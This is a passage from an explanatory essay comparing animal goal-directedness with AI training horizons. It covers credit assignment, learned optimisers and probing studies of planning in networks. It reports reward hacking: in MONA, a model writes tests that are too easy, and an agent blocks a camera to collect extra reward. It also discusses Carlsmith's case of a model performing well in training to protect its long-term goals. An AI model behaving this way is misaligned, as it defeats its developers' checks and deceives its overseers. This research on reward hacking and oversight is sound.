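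Okasha argues that this is a general problem with defining goals by behaviour alone, because many different goals can fit the same behaviour. A marble ends up at the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts, but nobody wants to say that it has a goal. A salmon can have a goal that it will never reach, if the stream it is swimming towards has dried up. He thinks that if goal-directed processes have anything real in common, the most promising candidate is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the end and helps to bring it about.

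Chis-Ciure and Levin offer a good example of such a state. Planarian flatworms can regrow a missing head, and a pattern of voltages across their tissues determines how many heads they grow after being cut. Researchers can rewrite this pattern. A worm may then have one head but a stored pattern for two, which makes no difference until it is injured. Changing the stored value thus changes the outcome the cells work towards, even though the present anatomy is the same. This is an important test that no first-time migrant has met, so the evidence for a stored target is in this respect better for a flatworm's heads than for a cuckoo's destination in Angola.

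Critics of this research complain that it stretches words such as "memory" and "decision" until they are only metaphors. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that whether a system has a goal always depends partly on the observer, and that such descriptions should be judged by whether they lead to discoveries. This is a reasonable way to choose research projects, but the 17-year goal does badly by this standard. An entomologist who assumed that nymphs were aiming at a particular calendar year would have predicted the wrong result on the peach trees.

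### Treating the organism as an agent

Biologists often talk as if organisms had the aims of natural selection, and usually know they are doing so. Okasha's example is the explanation that a swallow migrates because it wants to escape the cold. This may be false as a proximate explanation, but it can be a good way of stating what migration is for. In his 2018 book, Okasha calls this "agential thinking" and divides it into two types, depending on whether a biologist treats the evolved organism or selection itself as the agent.

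He argues that treating the organism as an agent is legitimate when its traits have a *unity of purpose*, meaning that they evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness. A swallow's wings, fat reserves and restlessness in autumn all contribute to its survival and breeding, so it makes sense to ask what a swallow that wanted to survive would do. Treating the swallow as an agent adds something to a list of its parts' functions, because only the whole bird can have an aim.

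An animal's traits sometimes benefit a parasite or some of the animal's genes at the animal's expense. When a liver fluke infects an ant, the ant climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle, so asking what the ant is trying to achieve would not explain the behaviour. In some fruit flies, genes on the X chromosome destroy sperm that carry a Y, which benefits those genes but reduces the fly's fertility.

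In a review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson doubts that unity of purpose can sharply separate agents from non-agents. People have many conflicting aims, and we still regard them as agents. One could also keep describing awkward cases in terms of agency by adding more psychology, for instance by saying that a plant "tolerates" the genes that make it sterile. Wilson is right that unity is a matter of degree, but if a biologist can always save the description by adding another attitude, it no longer explains very much.

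Gardner (2019) defends agential thinking on practical grounds. People who are stumped by a logical problem often solve it immediately when it is reframed in terms of agents with goals, so biologists who think this way are more likely to notice interesting patterns. This is a good argument for asking what a cicada "should" do if it wants to avoid being eaten, but it does not show that cicadas consider that question themselves.

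According to Wilson's review, Okasha is more suspicious of treating selection as the agent, which often leads to confusion. In the warbler example, mean fitness rises every year while the hard winters continue, from 0.84 in the first winter towards 1.2, so someone who thought of selection as trying to increase mean fitness would make correct predictions. In the tenth year, the same person would wrongly expect selection to prepare for the mild winters. Okasha concludes more generally that theory does not guarantee that selection maximises fitness, and that biologists have to show case by case that a trait is well adapted.

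A description of what cicadas are "trying" to do can therefore properly include the 17 years they live. But it describes the function of the wait, and does not imply that the nymph represents those years or that selection foresaw them.

### The wasp that repeated itself

People can easily see too much foresight in an animal. *Portia* spiders scan the ground as if planning a route, then take long detours to reach their prey, often losing sight of it on the way. Okasha cites experiments showing that they follow a simple rule based on whether horizontal lines are in view. People have also made the opposite mistake with the digger wasp *Sphex*.

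The wasp paralyses a cricket, puts it in a burrow with her eggs, closes the burrow and leaves for good. Her young later eat the cricket. Before dragging the cricket in, she leaves it at the entrance and goes inside, apparently to inspect the burrow. In a story that Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made famous, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. She comes out, drags it back to the entrance and goes inside again. The experimenter does this forty times, and she never takes the cricket straight in. Dennett and Hofstadter used the story as an example of behaviour that seems thoughtful but is really mechanical.

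Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the observation in 1879. Fabre also tried the experiment on a second colony of the same species, and those wasps began to drag their crickets straight in after two or three repetitions. The version that reached cognitive science came from a 1963 book by an engineer, Dean Wooldridge. His probable source also described, in the same paragraph, an American wasp that had stopped repeating the routine, but Wooldridge omitted this.

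Later results were just as mixed:

| Observers | Wasp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, around 1900 | One *Sphex ichneumonea* | On each of three days, took the prey straight in after at most seven repetitions |
| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repetitions, then stopped |
| Walter Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repetitions |
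| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times; 10 took the prey in; 5 gave up searching; 4 did not finish for other reasons |

Going inside again may also serve a purpose. Some of Teschner's wasps used the burrow to turn round, so they had to learn a new way of turning before they could skip the visit. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and checking the nest kept the prey from getting stuck.

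Keijzer concludes that the story is a poor guide to wasps, and that we can learn more from its popularity about people, who are quick to sort things into agents and non-agents. Even if the story were completely accurate, it would show little about horizons. A wasp that never broke out of the loop might still represent the cricket as something to get into the burrow, but have only one way of getting it there. If she does break out, she has changed how she handles a cricket a few inches away, which doesn't show that she has any idea of the larva that will eat it.

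Baerends found much better evidence of something like foresight in the same family of behaviours. *Ammophila adriaansei* looks after several nests at once and brings each larva caterpillars over several days. Before bringing caterpillars to a nest, she visits it without one. By changing the contents of artificial plaster nests, Baerends and his future wife showed that this visit determined how much food she brought for the rest of that day and even the next. She must therefore store something about each nest. This might be a represented goal, such as a number of caterpillars still to deliver, with a horizon of a day or so, or only a setting that keeps her hunting for longer. Although insects like her became the standard example of mindlessness, the evidence for a one-day horizon is at least as good for this wasp as for the scrub jays.

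### Facts and words

Some of these disagreements would remain even if we knew everything about the animals. Two biologists could agree about the sap, the critical weight and the four-year gate, and expect the same result from every experiment, but still disagree about whether a cicada nymph has the goal of emerging in year 17. They would be disagreeing about the word "goal". Okasha separates three uses of the word, which can mean an end that a process reliably reaches, a mental representation that produces behaviour, or an evolutionary function that biologists describe as if it were the organism's aim. The nymph has a goal in the third sense and arguably in the first, but there is no evidence that it has one in the second.

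How strict to be about the second sense is also partly a choice, since people can accept the same experimental results and still disagree about what to call goal-directed. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson requires a goal-directed action to pass the devaluation test and also to depend on whether it actually causes the outcome. Okasha thinks the second requirement is too strict. In experiments by de Kort and colleagues, reward affected where scrub jays stored food but not whether they stored it, so their choice of place would meet the requirement but their urge to store would not.

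Dennett would add that there is no sharp line between really having a goal and behaving as if one had it. Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right, but points out that there can still be clear cases on both sides.

Whether a young cuckoo stores a destination is a question of fact, because a stored destination and a list of headings would differ physically inside the bird. Nobody can yet test for a stored destination by giving the bird a new one. It is also a question of fact whether a jay in the evening represents the next morning, and whether a salmon feeding at sea is already using its memory of home.

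The claim about the dog raises both a verbal question and a factual one. Whether her body's preparations for puppies count as caring about something two months away depends partly on what we mean by "caring". Once we agree that caring requires a represented outcome, how far ahead a dog can look is a question of fact. Doctor and colleagues offer their answer only as probable.

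## AI training compared with natural selection

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward, even if the reward came much later. Like natural selection, training can therefore produce behaviour that fits a later event whether or not the system represents that event.

What changes during training is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The basic method works like this:

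1. The network takes in a description of its situation and gives each possible action a probability. The training software uses those probabilities to pick an action, and the situation changes.
2. This repeats until the episode ends. An episode might be one game or one conversation. At some point the software assigns rewards, which are just numbers, such as 1 for getting through a door.
3. For each action, the software adds up the rewards that came after it in the episode.
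4. The software adjusts the weights slightly, so that actions with a high total become more likely in similar situations and actions with a low total become less likely.

The next episode begins with the slightly altered network, and this repeats, often for many thousands of episodes. The software uses the reward number only to work out how to change the weights, so the network doesn't have to want the reward or even register it.

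### Credit for picking up a key

Developers often make later rewards count for less. In the basic method, which Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* sets out in an essay on AI motivations, the software strengthens an action at step t in proportion to its return:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. As a rule of thumb, training has a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, the sum of 1 + γ + γ² + …. A γ of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps and a γ of 0.99 gives 100. The cutoff is gradual, so with a γ of 0.99 a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its value.

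Suppose a network controls a figure in a maze. The figure picks up a key and 80 steps later opens a door, which earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the pick-up gets credit for 0.99⁸⁰, or about 0.45, of the reward. After enough episodes, the network will reliably take keys. With γ at 0.9, the credit would be only about 0.0002, and the habit might never form.

Training had a horizon of about 100 steps in this example, but the trained network may contain only the rule "see key, take key". It doesn't need to represent the door. The discount factor is part of the training software, which isn't needed after training. A different network might represent the open door and work out that it needs a key to get there. In this maze, both networks would take the key and earn the same reward, so training would not favour either.

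*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a similar example, in which a pattern inside a network makes it grab any trash near the centre of its view. If grabbing trash leads to reward, training strengthens the pattern. The essay uses the word "motivations" to predict what an AI system will do, without making any claim about what is inside it. Biologists do something close to this when they say that a swallow migrates to escape the cold.

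A long delay makes it hard to tell which actions led to the reward. If the figure spun round before picking up the key, the spin gets credit too, and only many more episodes will show that it was useless. *Learning to Present* (2026) describes this problem in AI agents that research and produce slides, where an agent takes more than 30 actions and a single reward at the end doesn't show which of them helped. The researchers therefore scored the slides after every action and rewarded each improvement immediately. Natural selection has no equivalent for a cicada, which doesn't gain extra descendants in year 9 for having waited correctly until then.

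Language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually get a single reward at the end of an episode. According to Redwood Research's essay, every action then has the same return, so the horizon depends on the length of the episode and not on the discount factor γ. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that a response ends when the model produces an end marker, so the model's own behaviour determines how long the episode lasts. Some developers give no reward to responses over a certain length. Redwood Research prefers to define an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which may include work from several separate conversations.

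Selection works on cicadas much like this kind of training, with a 17-year generation as one long episode and the number of descendants as the reward. It can also have something like a discount factor. In a growing population, offspring born early count for more because they start breeding sooner.

### Learned optimisers

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues distinguished what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. People design a bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap doesn't search for ways to keep it there. An optimiser, in their sense, searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training software is an optimiser because it searches for better weights. The network it produces might occasionally be one too. They called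 such a network a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser.

Their main illustration was evolution. Plants, they wrote, aren't trying to achieve anything and only carry out responses that selection has favoured. Human brains can search for ways to reach goals, but few people have the goal of spreading their genes. In a footnote, they cautioned that the analogy would not stand up to "intense scrutiny". They meant it to be evocative and, to some extent, to prove that such a thing can happen.

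A learned optimiser must do more than represent a goal. An adult starling that turns northwest from Switzerland is steering towards a place it remembers, but it may never compare one plan with another. A learned optimiser can also have a very short horizon, as a chess network would if it searched only two moves ahead.

Hubinger and colleagues were mostly concerned that a learned optimiser would have the wrong objective. If all the doors in the training mazes are red, a network that heads for doors will earn the same reward as one that heads for red things, until they are tested in a maze with blue doors and other things that are red. Training can leave the time limit of a goal just as uncertain as its object.

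### Goals that reach beyond the episode

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks in *Scheming AIs* (2023) whether training could give a model goals that extend beyond the episode. Suppose developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. It might learn the goal of getting coins within ten minutes, or of getting as many as possible over all time. A model with either goal could earn the same reward if training never forces a choice between coins now and more coins later.

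Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is whatever unit the developers choose, such as a game of chess. The *incentivised episode* is the period over which the consequences of an action can directly affect how training changes the model. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivised episode can last at most six months and may be much shorter. It can also be longer than the developers think. For example, language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), but the usual design also creates an incentive to do computation at one token that will help with later ones, so the incentivised episode can extend beyond a single token.

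Evolution can produce goals that extend further into the future than any effects it could have selected for. It has been running for a few billion years, so it can't have selected anyone for the effects of their actions in a trillion years, yet some people care about what happens then. Conversely, selection has acted on cicadas over 17-year life cycles, but no one has found evidence that they represent any future outcome. The timescale of the process that shapes an agent therefore sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for how far ahead the agent's goals extend.

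This doesn't mean such goals are likely in AI, but Carlsmith gives two ways they could arise. First, goals may have no time limit unless something adds one. A model that learns to solve mathematics problems in five minutes might still have the goal of getting a problem solved after the five minutes are up. Second, a model may measure time in tokens or simulated steps, and a limit in those units needn't match any limit in hours.

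The other way depends on the model understanding that it is in training. If it wants something in the future, it may try to earn high rewards now so that training doesn't change its goal. The long-term goal would then improve its performance, so training could strengthen the goal. But training changes weights in tiny steps, and a slightly longer horizon might bring no extra reward. Carlsmith compares this to turning a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family into someone who cares about the distant future by slightly adjusting the connections in his brain.

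There is also good reason to expect training to remove such goals. If the mathematics model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within a century, it earns no reward. Developers can also offer a model the chance to give up coins now for more coins later, and train it to refuse. This should work best on a model that doesn't know it is in training, because one that does might refuse only to protect its long-term goal.

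Carlsmith doubts that we can infer much from the human example. People who care about the next trillion years have mostly come to do so by reflecting on a messy mix of ordinary desires, and many people never reflect in this way. He thinks AI systems may also act partly from local habits, which he calls "sphex-ish" after the Sphex wasp. A model made up mostly of such habits might have no overall goal that could extend past the episode.

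### Far-sighted behaviour from a single number

An experiment by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, separates the horizon of training from that of the network especially clearly. They set γ to 0, so that training should have taken account of only the immediate reward. At each step, an agent either cooperated or defected, and its reward also depended on what it had done the step before:

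| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always increases the agent's reward by 0.5 at the current step but reduces it by 1 at the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. As expected, agents trained in the ordinary way learned to defect.

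The researchers then added an outer loop that resembles natural selection. They trained many agents side by side and periodically replaced the worst-scoring 20% with copies of agents from the best 20%. Large groups of agents now often learned to cooperate, giving up reward at one step for a larger benefit at the next, even though γ was still 0.

These agents can't have been looking ahead. Each consisted of one adjustable number that set its probability of defecting. An agent received no information about its situation and had nowhere to store a representation of the next step. The cooperation looked far-sighted only because the outer loop had copied agents that had already benefited from cooperating.

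Agents cooperated even when the outer loop copied the best scorers after every step, probably because an agent that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated just before. In the table, a steady cooperator gets 0 and a steady defector gets −0.5, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. A similar correlation can arise without an outer loop. When Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, three of five agents ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time.

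The researchers mostly undid the effect by rotating agents through copies of the environment, so that a different agent received the benefit of each act of cooperation. But agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when groups were small and copying was very frequent. The remedy also worked poorly in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender.

These were toy environments, and Carlsmith expects outer loops to have much weaker effects than direct training in most real systems. But developers also compare finished models and keep the ones they prefer, so the training horizon may depend on more than the discount factor in the software.

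### Training one step at a time

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) deliberately shortened the training horizon to stop AI systems from learning plans in which an early step makes it easier to cheat at a later one. Their method rewards each step separately, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. An overseer adds approval for steps that seem likely to be useful later, without waiting to see how they turn out.

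In one experiment, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests and again for passing them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing also reinforced the choice of tests, so the model learned to write correct tests that were too easy. It scored well on these, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests and higher on the withheld ones. Both versions tried writing easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this. The set-up was somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to start out as a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn.

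Another test varied the training horizon. A simulated agent had to push one of two blocks into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. The agent could collect two rewards by first using a block to obstruct the camera's view, then pushing both blocks in. Agents trained with a one-step horizon and good approval pushed in a single block, as intended. Agents with longer horizons learned to obstruct the camera.

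Farquhar and colleagues stress that a model trained this way can still act over long periods. A language model trained only to predict the next token can write a coherent paragraph, and a model trained on MONA's approval can learn to take steps whose benefits come much later. The foresight comes from the overseer, who judges whether a step will be useful. The model might learn to make the same judgement or only to take the kinds of steps the overseer likes.

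The method doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers instead of computing them. It also rules out good plans that no overseer would recognise in advance. In 2025 the researchers thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and proposed it for much more capable ones.

MONA also differs from natural selection in that a human overseer who expects a hard winter can reward preparations for it in advance, whereas winters had no effect on the make-up of the warbler population until they came.

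### Is evolution a good comparison?

Comparisons between AI training and evolution are usually part of arguments about values. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers can't rely on an AI ending up with the goals they train it to have. Selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people came to want things like sex and tasty food, and invented contraception once they could. By the same reasoning, an AI trained to please its developers might come to want something else and, once it was capable enough, pursue it in ways they never intended. The argument treats people much like the adaptation executors that Tooby and Cosmides described.

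The argument and much of the criticism predate the book. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that evolution and AI training change different things. Evolution selects genes that build a brain. The brain then learns over a lifetime, and what it learned is lost at death, except for what culture passes on. If a brain updates twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection takes one step. AI training updates the network itself, and developers can check the network during training. Pope concludes that people's indifference to genetic fitness is no evidence that AI systems will have the wrong values.

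This is a strong objection to predicting an AI's values from human history, but it matters less for time horizons. A cuckoo's heading and a cicada's timing seem to be largely inherited, so selection acted on the mechanism itself rather than on a learner that might have picked up something else. Updating a network directly also leaves open whether it learns "see key, take key" or a plan to reach the door. Even if evolution is a poor guide to what usually happens, humans still prove that a goal can have a longer horizon than the process that produced it.

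If Pope is right, learning within a lifetime is a closer parallel to AI training than evolution is. The simulated jays of Brea and colleagues fit this parallel well, because digging up good food strengthens their habit of storing it there, much as a reward strengthens an earlier action in AI training.

Kaj Sotala, who also writes about AI risk, makes a different objection, that fitness is a measure of selection and not its target. Selection may at one time favour bacteria that make a toxin and at another favour bacteria that don't. Biologists can describe both as selection for fitness, but nothing has pushed the bacteria consistently towards one goal. A Go program, by contrast, is rewarded for winning throughout its training. On this view, it is unsurprising that people don't aim at fitness, and their not doing so is little evidence about a system trained for one thing from the start.

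Defenders of the analogy reply that it works without a single, constant target, as long as selection produced broad drives, such as curiosity, that can lead to completely new behaviour when circumstances change. This seems right, but it makes the human example weaker evidence about systems with a steadier reward. On the question of horizons, Sotala's point is more of a help than a problem, because the warbler calculation doesn't require selection to have a target. Reward in AI training can also be a measure in this sense, since the software can use it to change a network that never represents it.

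*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues the opposite, that humans are a great success by evolution's own standard because they far outnumber any other great ape. A reply in the comments points out that selection raises a gene's share of the population, not the population's size. For example, a gene could make its carriers breed slightly more than others, while each copy in the population makes everyone, carriers included, breed slightly less. Such a gene would spread even if it eventually drove the species extinct. Competition between species might sometimes limit such genes, but a process with foresight would not let them spread in the first place.

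Other critics would rather compare AI training with selective breeding, because breeders, like AI developers, choose what to reward. In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, an optimist says that breeding basically works, citing loyal dogs and meaty livestock. A pessimist answers with breeding experiments that went wrong. Selecting insects for small populations produced insects that ate larvae, and selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop produced hens whose bullying made their neighbours lay less.

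Optimists think that a careful breeder could have predicted both results, and that AI developers have more control because they can give feedback on billions of examples. Pessimists reply that a system trained to look good to people will do so whatever it is really like. Evidence from farm animals can't settle this disagreement. Evidence about AI systems themselves should count for far more, and it is now much easier to get than when the evolutionary argument first became popular.

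### What carries over to horizons

For the narrower question of how far ahead a system looks, the comparison needs very little. Selection, breeding and reinforcement learning all make a pattern more common after it has paid off, and that is enough to produce far-sighted behaviour in something that represents no future at all. They differ in what they change and in whether foresight can enter from outside:

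| Process | What it changes | What counts as success | Can someone's forecast affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Shares of inherited types | Descendants | No |
| Selective breeding | Shares of inherited types | Whatever the breeder looks for | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | The weights of a network | Whatever the developers reward | Yes |

A plant breeder who expects droughts in ten years can start selecting drought-resistant wheat today. The wheat will then be ready for a change that its ancestors never experienced, even though it did not foresee the change itself. An AI system can likewise be ready for a new situation because its developers anticipated it, so good behaviour in a situation that never came up in training may reflect the developers' foresight rather than the system's own.

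The comparison with natural selection doesn't show which kind of mechanism training is likely to produce. Under the simplest assumptions of the behavioural selection model, three very different systems could all behave the way training rewards most. One pursues reward, so it looks ahead to the end of the episode. Another seeks power years from now and performs well in order to get it. The third is a patchwork of habits like "see key, take key" and may not look ahead at all. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* emphasises that such systems could behave almost identically in training and then lead to radically different outcomes in use.

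A record of their rewards would not distinguish these systems, just as a cuckoo's arrival in Angola does not show how it navigated. But unlike a biologist studying a cuckoo, a developer can make a thousand copies of a network, put each in a different situation and measure the activity inside it.

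## Whether trained networks represent future outcomes

Researchers can measure the activity inside a network, change it, and observe what the network does next. This lets them test whether the network represents a future outcome much more directly than they can with a young cuckoo.

### Reading and rewriting a network

A network processes its input in a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. To *probe* a network, researchers run it on thousands of examples, record its activations, and fit a simple formula, called a probe, that uses them to predict something about the future, such as the network's move after next. If the probe also works on new examples, the activations probably contain that information. A complicated probe might compute the answer itself, so researchers keep probes simple and compare them with probes fitted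 to the raw input or to an untrained network's activations.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. A probe fitted to a cuckoo's brain might predict that the bird would winter in Angola even if the brain held only a list of headings. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the simpler example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, even though counting in twos doesn't require planning.

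*Intervention* means changing a network's activations to see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Researchers can copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another (activation patching), or add chosen numbers to them (steering). If they replace what looks like a plan to go left with what looks like a plan to go right, and the network goes right, those activations helped to cause its choice. Only intervention can show that a network uses a representation. It doesn't establish what the representation stands for, because changing a driver's memory of the last road sign could also change where she turns.

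### Looking ahead in chess

Most strong chess programs search, trying out possible moves and replies before choosing. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a network to play without searching (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024). They took positions from 10 million online games and used Stockfish, a leading program that does search, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The network learned to predict these 15 billion estimates and played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data.

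These results don't show whether the network looks ahead. Stockfish had already done the searching, so the network might only have learned which kinds of position Stockfish rates highly.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked inside a different network, which suggests moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They ran it without the engine's usual search. The network is unusually easy to study because it has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network didn't, because simple rules of thumb were less likely to solve these. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move counting both players' moves.

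A probe predicted the square where the third move would end with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on an untrained copy of the network. The researchers then replaced the activations on one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered board. Replacing the activations on the third move's square, h4 in the example, reduced the network's preference for the right first move by the equivalent of a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The most important of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move ended, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

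They also found that one number, out of about 1.5 million like it in the network, controls how much information passes from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting it to zero was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

In these puzzles, then, the network represents a later move and uses it to choose the present one. It looks only a short way ahead, and Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about several lines of play, though both depend heavily on the position.

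The network's lookahead doesn't always determine its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found 8,648 puzzles in which the network's middle layers had reached the winning move but its final output was a different one. Jenner's tests showed that it was still looking ahead normally in these puzzles. Most of them called for a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers steered it away from safe play, it chose the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

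### Plans in a box-pushing game

Leela's network learned from games in which a search had chosen the moves, so its training data contained the results of looking ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned only from rewards. It played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Planning is useful because a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. The agent was built without a world model, a component that predicts what each action would lead to.

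The researchers fitted probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when given the agent's activations than when given the raw board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Some paths grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate.

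They then used the probes to rewrite the plans. A probe has a list of numbers *w* for each possible answer, such as "step here from the left" or "never step here", and it gives that answer a high score when the activations *g* at a square line up with *w*. The same list can be used to change the agent's plan:

new *g* = *g* + *w*

The team built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The agent normally took the short route. The team added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, with results for randomly generated probes in brackets.

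| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Agent pushes the box the long way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| 2 | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| 3 | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The random probes sometimes worked too, perhaps because almost any disturbance can divert the agent from the short route. But the real probes worked much better, and in the examples the team examined, the agent's whole plan changed to fit the new route.

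Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of how a Sokoban network does this. Some of its activations store the direction in which it will push a box from each square. Its weights extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route form. This comes close to a learned optimiser, because the network searches for a route that gets the boxes to their targets. It learned this search from rewards alone, but it represents only outcomes within the current puzzle.

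### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Anthropic's researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes selects a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Because language models produce one token at a time, the model could instead have looked for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Given a line ending in "grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activations for "rabbit" and "habit" had already appeared at the line break between the two lines.

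When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. It often changed the rest of the line to suit, much as a bird given a new destination would change its headings. However, the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some of the plans.

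Studies published in 2026 disagree about how common this is. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered 23 models, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, at a single token near the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme and often the words leading up to it. In one model, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers concluded that all the models plan ahead to some extent.

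By Hanna and Ameisen's stricter standard, a model plans only if its representation of a later word both causes that word and makes the model write something that prepares for it. The 14-billion-weight version of the language model Qwen-3 met this standard over very short distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it wrote "an" because it was about to write "accountant", and suppressing the activations for "accountant" made "an" less likely.

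Couplets were harder. Steering could change the rhyme in the larger Qwen-3 models, but the new words leading up to it didn't make it any more likely than the original words had. The models seemed to write most of the second line with little planning, then use the first line to find the right sound near the end.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a probe can predict a model's later output from activations that have little effect on that output. In the largest models of three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B followed the new rhyme in up to 63% of completions, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two models still relied on the last word of the first line. The 63% is uncertain because the experiment used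 only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between the models is clear.

A model that relies on that last word may not be representing the future, because activations that record the sound of "grab it" describe text already on the page. Changing those activations will change the rhyme, just as changing a salmon's memory of its stream might change where it goes years later, but neither the activations nor the memory has to be a goal at that point. Steering at the last word is therefore weaker evidence of planning than Anthropic's injection of a particular word at the line break, although the changes Maar and colleagues found in the middle of the line do suggest some planning.

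### Useful later or prepared for later

Researchers already knew that a language model's activations at one token contain information about later tokens. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something that is no use at the present token because it will help later. In the *breadcrumbs* explanation, the model computes what it needs for the present token, and this also turns out to help later.

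To separate the two, Wu and colleagues changed how training assigns credit. Training tries to reduce the total prediction error, or loss, over a text of n tokens:

total loss = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

What the model computes at token 5 can affect the loss at that token, ℓ₅, and the loss at every later token. Ordinary training takes all of these effects into account. The paper's "myopic" training adjusts the computation at token 5 only for its effect on ℓ₅, so it doesn't encourage pre-caching, though breadcrumbs can still occur.

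On an artificial task designed to require pre-caching, the myopic models did little better than always answering zero, while ordinary models did very well. The difference was much smaller on normal text. GPT-2, a small language model, reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that couldn't use earlier tokens at all. Breadcrumbs therefore seem to explain most of the benefit GPT-2 gets from earlier tokens. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, but the largest one tested had only 2.8 billion weights.

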